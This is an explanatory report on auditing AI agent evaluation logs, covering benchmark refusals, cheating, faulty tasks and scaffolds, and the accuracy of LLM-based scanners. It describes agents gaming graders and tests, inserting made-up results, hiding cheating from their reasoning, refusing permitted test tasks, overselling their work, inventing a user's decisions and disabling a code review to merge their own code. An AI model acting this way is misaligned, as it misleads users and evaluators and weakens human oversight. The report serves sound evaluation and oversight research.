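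Both projects also publish their manuals in a form meant for language models. Each page of Docent's documentation begins by directing the reader to an index of all the others, and the full text is available as one file of about 258,000 characters, or roughly 65,000 tokens, which a current model can read at once. An agent that reads the manual is less likely to invent commands, but it may copy the manual's mistakes. For example, an agent that adapted the sample query for success rates could give the user a wrong rate.

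Instructions also go out of date. *AGENTS.md* lists GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the current frontier models, but all three are about a year old. Automatic updates solve this but make analyses harder to repeat. If a Claude Code user turns on automatic updates for Inspect Skills, every change to the skills takes effect in the next session. Codex users get changes only when they update to a new release. Two people who make the same request on the same day could therefore have agents following different instructions. The simplest safeguard is to save the program the agent wrote, because a colleague can rerun it without the agent or its skills.

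## What audits of stored logs have found

Evaluators can audit saved logs to check whether the scores are valid. This takes little compute because no agent has to run again. But when auditors find a fault, they often can't tell what the score would have been without it.

### Runs in which the agent never tried

The UK AISI audit of October 2025 covered the 6,390 hacking runs mentioned in the first section, in which each of nine models attempted 71 tasks ten times. UK AISI anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with a letter for each developer and higher numbers for newer models. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string, called a flag, and enter it with a submit tool, which allowed any number of guesses. A run ended when the agent entered the right flag, exceeded the model's input limit or used 2.5 million tokens.

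UK AISI used pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. With ten attempts per task, the newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of tasks, and success rose steadily with release date, so the scores gave little cause for concern.

The team read some failed runs from ten of the tasks and noticed that a few models refused to take part. They then counted the messages in every run. Most runs had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 were mostly successes, since finding the flag ends the run. But about 30 percent of B4's runs had around 800 messages. In these runs, 95 percent of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which the model usually typed into the submit tool. The harness treated the apology as a flag and replied that it was wrong, and the model apologised again.

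The tool counts pointed to the same problem. B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 runs, or 85 times per run on average. If nearly all of those calls came from the 213 or so long runs, those runs averaged about 280 each.

An evaluator could run both counts as structured queries after every evaluation, then read two or three of the unusual transcripts to find out what happened.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt. Its chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts is 97 percent. If it refuses a random 30 percent of its attempts, that chance falls only to about 91 percent. But if it refuses every attempt on 30 percent of the tasks, it can't score above 70 percent.

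B4 seems to have been closer to the second case. UK AISI took one failed run from each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of them B4 hardly used its command line or Python. UK AISI couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. The team didn't rerun B4 with a different prompt, so nobody knows how much higher the score would have been.

Other models gave up more gradually. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75 percent of their messages. After each message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted the model to continue, and these exchanges used tokens and cluttered the model's input. A1, B2 and B3 also wrote messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. Their messages tended to get longer during a run, and the long ones tended not to include tool calls. A1 began one farewell message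 with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and went on to explain that it couldn't reach the files it needed.

UK AISI calls this behaviour soft refusal. But an agent that had run out of ideas would leave much the same record, and message lengths can't distinguish the two.

The audit also found a problem with the reasoning settings. UK AISI had set the reasoning models to "high" and allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, but developer A's models used hardly any. Their scores might therefore be too low for a reason unrelated to the tasks.

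A keyword search of B5's runs found a standard apology in 10 percent and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31 percent, but a language model scan flagged almost none of B5's messages. The scan covered only a small subset of the runs and read only the commentary in each message, which was empty in more than three quarters of B5's messages. An analyst relying on the scan alone would have missed most of B5's refusals.

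UK AISI scanned so few runs partly because of the cost. GPT-4.1 read each message separately for each question, which UK AISI found more reliable than giving it a whole transcript. Scanning 90 failed runs cost about £30 per question, so scanning all 6,390 runs would have cost around £2,100 per question, or somewhat less because successful runs are shorter. The team checked the labels only by looking at examples, so the percentages are rough.

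### Passes that agents did not earn

Unlike refusals, which make scores too low, cheating makes them too high. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports on a search for cheating in CAISI's old evaluation logs, using a tool that relied on a language model. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. This definition depends on the evaluator's intention. As CAISI's *Background* to the study explains, an agent still spoils the measurement if it uses a loophole without realising it is one.

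| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

In CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a known flaw in its software. The grader checks only whether the attack had the right effect, such as making the server stop responding. In one run, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead it overwhelmed the server with a stream of random data, and the grader passed it. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the cheating.

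People checked every successful case in the table, so few are likely to be false alarms. Nobody checked all the runs the tool left unflagged, and CAISI warns that these may include more cases. Hamin and Edelman therefore present the rates as lower bounds.

The averages are low, but the rates differ between models. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All five cases of tailoring a solution to the tests came from o4-mini, making up 1 percent of its runs. A difference of one percentage point can change the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard.

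Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files on at least one task, but the edits had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading. The low rates of successful cheating are thus partly due to good defences, and perhaps also to tasks that agents could solve honestly. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tested models on versions of benchmarks that were impossible to solve as intended. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

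CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark. The table therefore shows how often agents cheated successfully in one organisation's archive. They did so 16 times as often on CVE-Bench as on Cybench, but that ratio may not hold in general.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, drew on a larger and more varied set of logs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, at a cost of about $40,000. Their findings about behaviour come from 2,184 of these runs, about a tenth, on four of the benchmarks, which they analysed using Docent with GPT-5 as the reader.

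Some of the shortcuts in the logs are guesses. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the code. In one run, o4-mini couldn't get the code to work, so it guessed which methods typically use the most energy and have the shortest waiting time. DeepSeek V3 edited a script to insert made-up numbers. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to calculate a grid of values but returned all zeros.

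The paper also reports eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research questions, in which an agent came across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a scientific paper. Kirgis and colleagues later cited this work as an example of agents copying answers. But the three cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail are less clear. In two of them, the agent found the answer and carried on without using it. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read in the dataset that the nearest late-night eatery to a park in Connecticut was a McDonald's, then searched for that restaurant's opening hours to confirm it. The eight cases show that agents could find the answers, but not that eight scores were wrong.

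To check Docent's labels, the team read 116 flagged runs. They agreed with 87 percent of the flags for violating instructions on AssistantBench, 94 percent of the same type of flag on an airline benchmark, and all 31 flags for agents that verified their own work on CORE-Bench. With only 31 cases, the true error rate for that last label could still be almost 10 percent. The team didn't check flags for shortcuts or cheating, so the paper supports its most striking findings with individual examples rather than a measured precision. They also didn't look for missed cases in unflagged runs, because reading such long transcripts would have taken too much work.

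In July 2026 UK AISI published a follow-up about cheating in its own hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat, and gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. That rate isn't comparable with CAISI's rates, because UK AISI counted attempts as well as successes and defined cheating as any action outside the task's scope.

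The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. They also did not reliably admit it when asked, according to UK AISI. A scanner for cheating therefore needs the tool calls as well as the reasoning.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

At CAISI's rates, cheating would move most scores by a point or less. METR found a much larger effect in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

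METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR calculated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, using the same runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
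| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. To take an invented example of how this can happen, an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It passes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 percent and a time horizon shorter than 20 hours. Counting it as success gives a rate of 70 percent and a longer horizon. Leaving out the four attempts gives a rate of exactly 50 percent. The scoring of a few attempts at the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially.

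Each method assumes something about how the agent would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would have failed every time, which is probably too harsh, because an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting it as success assumes that the agent would have succeeded every time. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, but agents may well cheat more on tasks they find hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

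METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. Searching the logs for cheating didn't produce a corrected score, but without that search METR would have had only the misleading estimate of over 270 hours.

Any cheating that METR missed counts as honest success in all three estimates, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

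METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But a drop in the cheating found in a later model's logs would be hard to interpret, because the model may be cheating less or hiding it better.

### Faults in the scaffold and the tasks

Faults in the software around an agent can also produce a wrong score, even when the agent does nothing unusual. Kapoor and colleagues found such a fault in τ-Bench Airline (also written TAU-bench), the airline benchmark from their manual check. In this customer service simulation, a language model plays a customer who wants to change or cancel a flight, and the agent has to look up the booking, follow the airline's written policy and make the right changes in a database.

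The benchmark's official code included a scaffold that gives the agent worked examples before it starts. While analysing the logs with Docent, the team found that these examples came from the test. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard all the scores.

The leaked examples were in a file in the public code, so a short program that compared this file with the test tasks would have found the overlap before the first run. Kapoor and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody would have noticed the leak without automated log analysis. But nobody had thought to make that comparison, and reading the logs for other reasons revealed the leak.

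The discarded runs were still useful as evidence of mistakes, because a leak that helps agents pass can't explain their errors. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. In another, GPT-5 failed to charge for an extra bag.

AssistantBench agents received conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, while the scaffold's were to set a "success" field to false and explain. Some agents followed the scaffold's instructions, and the grader marked their explanations as wrong answers, so agents could lose points for reporting that they hadn't found the information.

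Kapoor and colleagues also measured how often various problems occurred in failed and successful runs. These figures need careful reading:

| Benchmark | Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | agent broke an instruction | 67% | 45% |
| AssistantBench | environment blocked the agent | 56% | 2% |
| CORE-Bench | agent broke an instruction | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | environment blocked the agent | 40% | 11% |
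| SciCode | environment blocked the agent | 44% | 28% |
| SciCode | a tool call failed | 98% | 100% |

(A SciCode run counts as successful here if the agent passed at least one part of the task.)

According to the paper's summary, agents broke an instruction in over 60 percent of failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. But on AssistantBench they also did so in 45 percent of successful runs, so breaking an instruction often did not lower the score. Almost every run on SciCode had a failed tool call, so the presence of one does not help explain why a run failed.

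The largest contrast, 56 percent against 2 percent, comes mostly from the rubric. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 was told to flag a blocked environment only if the agent never gave a final answer. A run without an answer can hardly succeed, so the label was bound to be rare among successes. The 56 percent figure still suggests that browser crashes ended many of the failed runs, but the ratio between the two figures is a poor measure of how much crashes reduce an agent's chances. The paper also acknowledges that removing an obstacle might lead to success or only to the next obstacle.

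Kirgis and colleagues returned to τ-Bench Airline to check whether the tasks themselves were sound. They used a scaffold that didn't leak and 13 newer and older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured pass∧k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. This is much stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing on each attempt has a pass∧5 of 59 percent and a pass@5 of almost 100 percent. The stricter measure suits customer service, where an airline needs the agent to succeed every time.

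If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and passes cᵢ of them, the estimate over T tasks is:

pass∧k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only passes. If an agent passes nine out of ten attempts at a task, 126 of the 252 groups of five contain only passes, and the task contributes 0.5. With exactly five attempts, a task contributes 1 if the agent passed them all and 0 otherwise.

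Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, such as a seat-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. When the team dropped all 25 tasks, the mean pass∧5 of the 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

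This near-doubling sounds like a discovery about the agents, but it follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The original mean is the average of the 25 tasks that the team kept and the 25 that it dropped. If the dropped tasks have a mean of d, then:

(25 × 40.0 + 25 × d) / 50 = 20.8, so d = 1.6 percent

Almost no agent passed the dropped tasks reliably. If everyone scores zero on half of a test, removing that half doubles the mean, whether the tasks are broken or sound but very hard. The rise from 20.8 to 40.0 percent therefore can't show that the tasks were broken, and evidence for that has to come from the tasks themselves.

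That evidence is fairly good. Kirgis and colleagues list each task with the error they found, so anyone can check the list against the public benchmark. They learned only after finishing their analysis that a group at Amazon had also reviewed the 50 tasks. The Amazon group flagged 24, and 20 of these were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. If the two groups had picked tasks at random, they would have shared about 12.

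A more cautious estimate drops only the 20 tasks that both groups flagged, which gives a mean of between 33 and 35 percent for the remaining 30. The five disputed tasks can add very little, because they and the 20 dropped tasks together have a mean of only 1.6 percent. This is still a large increase, though well short of double.

The team's search method is a more serious problem. It began with tasks on which the agents succeeded less than 5 percent of the time and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. This is a sensible way to find broken tasks, because every agent will fail a task with a wrong answer key, and the agents that follow the policy best may fail it most, but it is a poor way to estimate how faults affect the mean score. The language models that helped with the search also had instructions to stop if the grader had passed the run, so they could flag tasks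 where good work had failed but not tasks where bad work had passed. Dropping the latter would have lowered the scores, so the net effect of all the errors could be smaller than the reported rise.

A fairer audit would have examined a random sample of tasks, or all 50, and looked for errors in both directions without showing the reviewers how the agents had scored.

The 40.0 percent also doesn't measure how the agents would score on a repaired benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues say the original test under-elicited the agents' capability by about half. This assumes that the agents would do as well on the 25 faulty tasks, once repaired, as on the other 25, but those tasks could be harder even without the errors. To find out, someone would have to repair them and run the agents again.

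The errors may matter less to a company choosing between agents than the doubling suggests. If nearly all agents fail the faulty tasks, removing those tasks roughly doubles every agent's score and leaves the ranking much the same. The errors matter more to someone deciding whether any agent is reliable enough to use.

A second analysis in the same case study did find a difference between agents that their overall scores didn't show. It used 13 of the 25 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and a language model identified the runs in which the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into breaking the policy. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline would want to know about a difference this large.

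### From test logs to real use

All of these audits used logs from tests, where the auditor knows the task and usually the right answer. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead examines 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Somewhat more than half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest came from Transluce's staff. None of the sessions were benchmark runs, so there was no test for the agents to recognise and change their behaviour in response to.

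Transluce looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than it is. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by switching off tests. Transluce counted a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or if the misconduct was blatant.

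| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, a broken planning tool that was supposed to ask the user questions returned 16 empty replies. After each one, the agent recorded a specific choice as if the user had made it, then saved the whole list as the user's decisions. The user asked where the answers had come from. In another session, a project's rules required a review before anyone could merge new code. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own code, and put the requirement back.

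Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions using a detailed rubric for each behaviour, which Transluce refined on 100 random sessions and a small set labelled by people. To avoid false alarms among the severe cases, the rubrics required strong evidence for a severe label, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each severe label, and people reviewed the cases on which the two models disagreed. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though Transluce doesn't report how many cases the process missed.

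The difference between the two sources matters more than either rate. Transluce's conclusion gives the severe rates as 1.9 and 1.8 percent of all 8,600 transcripts, but those figures are for SWE-chat alone. Each rate would be about 1.1 percent across both sources combined. Even that means little as a general rate, because it depends on how many sessions came from each source.

A single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, almost half the total. Without those cases the rate would be a little over 1 percent, unless this user also contributed a large share of the sessions. Transluce suggests that this user's strict code review rules may have led to more cases by giving the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no required checks and so could not contain any evasion, which means that a careful user's agents can appear worse than a careless user's.

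A better measure would divide the cases by the number of sessions that had a check to evade. If a quarter of SWE-chat sessions had one, the severe rate among those sessions would be 7.6 percent instead of 1.9 percent. If Transluce's staff used fewer formal checks, that might explain part of the gap between the two sources. Their projects, instructions and choice of models could also contribute.

Real sessions are also harder to judge than test runs because they have no answer key. Agents often skipped failing tests, saying the tests had been failing before the agents changed anything. They seldom checked this, and an auditor with only the transcript can't check it either. Sometimes the user's reaction was the only evidence of how good the work was, and some users left early or withdrew complaints. One agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections, and the user responded by asking it to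 commit more changes. The user may have been glad to skip the usual process.

Comparisons between models are weaker still. In SWE-chat, Opus 5 flagged overselling in 62 percent of the 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 percent of the 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. These samples are small, and people had chosen the models for different kinds of work. In UK AISI's audit, every model attempted the same 71 tasks ten times, so B4's refusals stood out against eight other models. Transluce would have to give each model the same tasks to make a similar comparison.

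## How accurate automated readers are

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's figures for broken instructions and Transluce's figures for overselling come from labels that a language model assigned, so they are only as accurate as those labels. A scanner can miss a run that has the problem or flag a run that doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of affected runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected runs that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged runs that have the problem, and it is what someone who opens those runs will mostly notice. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all runs that have the problem.

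To measure any of these, an evaluator needs correct labels for some of the runs, and those usually come from people.

### Building and checking a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps and illustrate them with their search for refusals in hacking tests:

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether anything had gone wrong that would make the scores invalid.
2. Prepare a database of logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs and loaded the rest, 1,247 transcripts from four models, into Inspect Scout.
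3. Explore the logs. They read some low-scoring runs, noticed the refusals, and found that a keyword search missed some of them.
4. Refine the question. The broad worry about validity became a narrower question: did agents fail because they refused?
5. Develop the scanner. They defined the four refusal labels and tried the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more.
6. Validate the scanner. They compared its labels with a person's.
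7. Use the results. They counted refusals for each model. An evaluator could also rerun the tasks that agents had refused.

Much of the guide's advice on the fifth step is about making the scanner and the human labellers answer the same question. Both use the same rubric, which should contain everything that defines a label, including examples of what does and doesn't count. The prompt should only explain how to apply the rubric and format the answer. An "other" label lets the scanner report cases that the rubric doesn't cover. Models respond differently to the same rubric, so the scanner needs to be validated again when the model changes.

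For the sixth step, the guide recommends choosing transcripts from every label and from both passing and failing runs. The sample must also include runs the scanner didn't flag. The leaderboard's manual check covered only flagged runs, so it could measure precision but not sensitivity. Ideally, the people who label the sample don't see the scanner's answers or know what the researcher expects to find. One careful person is enough to label objective features, but subjective ones need several people.

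In the refusal example, a researcher labelled the validation set of 400 transcripts alone, because the team considered refusals relatively objective. The scanner scored an F1 of 0.998. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either of them is low. A scanner that flags every run has perfect sensitivity, but if only a tenth of the runs contain the behavior it is looking for, its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

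The near-perfect score of 0.998 is weak evidence about the final scanner because it was measured under an older definition of indirect refusal. After reviewing these results, the team widened the definition and compared the scanner with the same validation set again. This second comparison reused the transcripts that had prompted the change, so a fresh sample would have been a better test. The guide also leaves unclear which model produced the score, since it lists GPT-5 as the scanner but reports the result for Claude Sonnet 4.

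Refusals are also among the easiest behaviors for a scanner to detect, because the agent usually writes that it won't do the task, and a reader doesn't need to know much about the benchmark to understand this.

### A harder test

Flaws in a benchmark are harder to recognise, because the reader has to know how the benchmark is supposed to work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* tested Scout scanners for four kinds of flaw, which the team adapted from the checklist by Zhu and colleagues:

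| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Ground truth access | the agent can get the answer without doing the task |
| Guessing vulnerability | there are so few plausible answers that a guess may pass |
| Answer format ambiguity | the instructions leave out something the grader requires |
| Tool failure | something the agent needs is broken or missing |

People and scanners graded each transcript from 0 to 3. A 0 means no evidence of the flaw, and a 1 means possible evidence. A 2 means a clear flaw that doesn't seem to have affected the result, and a 3 means a flaw that changed whether the agent passed. For most of the analysis, the team counted transcripts graded 2 or 3 as flawed.

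The team developed the scanners on one set of transcripts and then froze them before the test. The development set contained few clear flaws, so the team planted some, for example by putting the solution in an agent's instructions and telling it not to reveal that it knew. The team hid the planted instructions from the scanners. Many agents did the task honestly, and some failed it despite having the answer. Those transcripts showed little or no sign of the leak, so a scanner that can detect an agent using a leaked answer may still have no way to detect a leak that the agent ignored.

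The test runs came from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, CVE-Bench, KernelBench (writing code for graphics chips) and τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned them with the same prompts. People then reviewed 742 transcripts, a total that counts a transcript twice if it was checked for two kinds of flaw.

Because flaws were rare, the team oversampled flagged runs, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs per benchmark. They then weighted each review by the number of runs it represented. The weighting can change the results a lot. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 reviewed runs in which people found an ambiguous answer format, but its estimated sensitivity is only 25 percent because the six it missed represent many more unflagged runs that nobody read.

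| Flaw | Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Guessing vulnerability | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
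| Answer format ambiguity | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

F1 scores range from 0.14 to 0.74. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17 percent of the runs with a tool failure and 8 percent of the runs without one, so its flags do little to distinguish the two. Kirgis and colleagues argued that a model can read logs well even if it is an unreliable agent, because reading is easier than acting. Their argument fits the refusal example much better than it fits these results.

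Some estimates are very imprecise. People confirmed 62 cases of ground truth access but only 20 ambiguous formats, 19 guessable tasks and 10 tool failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to tool failures runs from 42 to 100 percent. The team did little to optimise the prompts, and both scanners used mid-tier models from early 2026, so a current model with a better prompt might do considerably better.

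A scanner can repeat the same mistakes across runs, so running it twice is a poor substitute for checking it against people. On ground truth access in the development set, GPT-5.4's grades from repeated runs had an agreement of 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Its agreement with people was only 0.50.

Using two different models is more useful. If an evaluator flags a run whenever either model does, sensitivity to ambiguous formats rises to 61 percent, but this also produces more false alarms than GPT-5.4 alone.

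### Confirmed flaws and false alarms

In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts in order and report the label of the orange line in the final plot. The agent opened the plotting script, which contained the label, and later considered skipping the slow steps. It never ran the scripts. The human reviewer and Sonnet 4.6 both graded this a 3.

People confirmed several other problems in CORE-Bench. Some agents guessed that a p-value was "<0.05" because scientific papers often report that. The grader could reject "light blue" when the answer key said "blue". Many tasks didn't specify how many digits a number should have. The team knew of no earlier report that CORE-Bench exposed answers or was vulnerable to guessing.

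SWE-bench Verified had a different mix of problems. Sonnet 4.6, working as the agent on a bug in the web framework Django, found the official fix in the git history and copied it, including the comments. In other tasks, the bug report spelled out the fix, leaving little to solve. Some agents wrote reasonable fixes but failed because hidden tests required details that the bug report didn't mention, such as the name of a directory.

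Many of the false alarms came from missing context. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled because setting up the environment is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often labelled this a tool failure, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated it as intended. In τ²-Bench, a customer service agent told a simulated customer which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 graded this a 3 for leaking the answer, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer gave it a 0. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged nearly every run for access to secret information, although getting that information is the goal of a hacking task.

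A few sentences in the prompt about how each benchmark works would probably prevent most of these mistakes. But someone has to write them for every benchmark, and until that is done, a scanner that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another.

More context wouldn't settle every case. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a server with a secret key that apparently came from its training data. Both scanners and the human reviewer graded this a 1. The key is public, so a real attacker could also know it. Whether using it is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

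### From flags to rates

Suppose an evaluator runs GPT-5.4's tool failure scanner on 1,000 transcripts, of which 3 percent contain a tool failure. With a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.89, the result would be roughly this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| No tool failure | 107 | 863 | 970 |
| Total | 129 | 871 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 129 flags are right, so precision is about 17 percent. The scanner is wrong about only 11 percent of the unaffected runs, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the real cases by almost five to one. In general:

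precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 30 percent of the transcripts had a tool failure, the same scanner would have a precision of 74 percent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that precision measured on one benchmark holds on another.

A precision of 17 percent can still be good enough for finding cases. A person who read the 129 flagged transcripts would find 22 of the 30 tool failures, compared with about four in a random sample of the same size.

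It is much worse for estimating how common tool failures are, because the scanner flags 12.9 percent of the runs when the true rate is 3 percent. An evaluator who knows the scanner's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this. The flag rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

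prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.129 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.019 / 0.63, or 3 percent.

When the problem is rare, a small error in specificity can change the corrected estimate a lot. The study's confidence interval for this specificity runs from 0.88 to 0.90, which corresponds to estimates from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. If specificity were 0.87, the estimate would be slightly below zero, so false alarms alone could account for all the flags. Specificity could easily differ by a few points on a new benchmark, given how the scanners misread CVE-Bench and τ²-Bench.

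The correction is practically useless for Sonnet 4.6's tool failure scanner. The scanner's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is only 0.09, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 11 points.

The scanner may make more mistakes on one agent's transcripts than on another's, which can distort a comparison between them. For instance, it might wrongly flag more tool failures for an agent that talks a lot about errors. An evaluator should check a sample of labels for each agent before reporting a difference between them.

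### How many clean transcripts are enough

Evaluators also want to know how many transcripts they must read before they can stop. Suppose 5 percent of all transcripts are flawed and a reader notices 80 percent of flaws. The reader then has a 4 percent chance (0.05 × 0.8) of finding a flaw in each randomly sampled transcript, and a 0.96ⁿ chance of finding none in n transcripts. For 75 transcripts that chance is 4.7 percent, so finding no flaws in 75 transcripts rules out a flaw rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

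The number of transcripts needed is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sensitivity × flaw rate)

| Reader's sensitivity | To rule out 5% | To rule out 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 119 |
| 80% | 74 | 149 |
| 50% | 119 | 239 |
| 25% | 239 | 478 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* assumes that people detect 80 percent of flaws and scanners detect 50 percent. For a flaw rate of 5 percent, it estimates that people need about 75 transcripts to find a flaw and scanners need about 120. For a rate of 2.5 percent, it gives 99 transcripts for a perfect reader and 199 for a scanner, but those numbers are correct for a rate of 3 percent.

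The team assumed a sensitivity of 50 percent to be cautious, but in their own test five of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw scored lower. GPT-5.4 catches only a quarter of ambiguous formats, so it would need 239 clean transcripts to rule them out at the 5 percent level.

The formula also assumes that a person checks every flag, so that false alarms don't count as flaws, and that the transcripts are independent. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. An evaluator who reads ten runs of each of 12 tasks has 120 transcripts but only 12 chances to come across a broken task. If 5 percent of tasks are broken, there is a 54 percent chance that none of the 12 is. Reading one run of each of 120 tasks is better.

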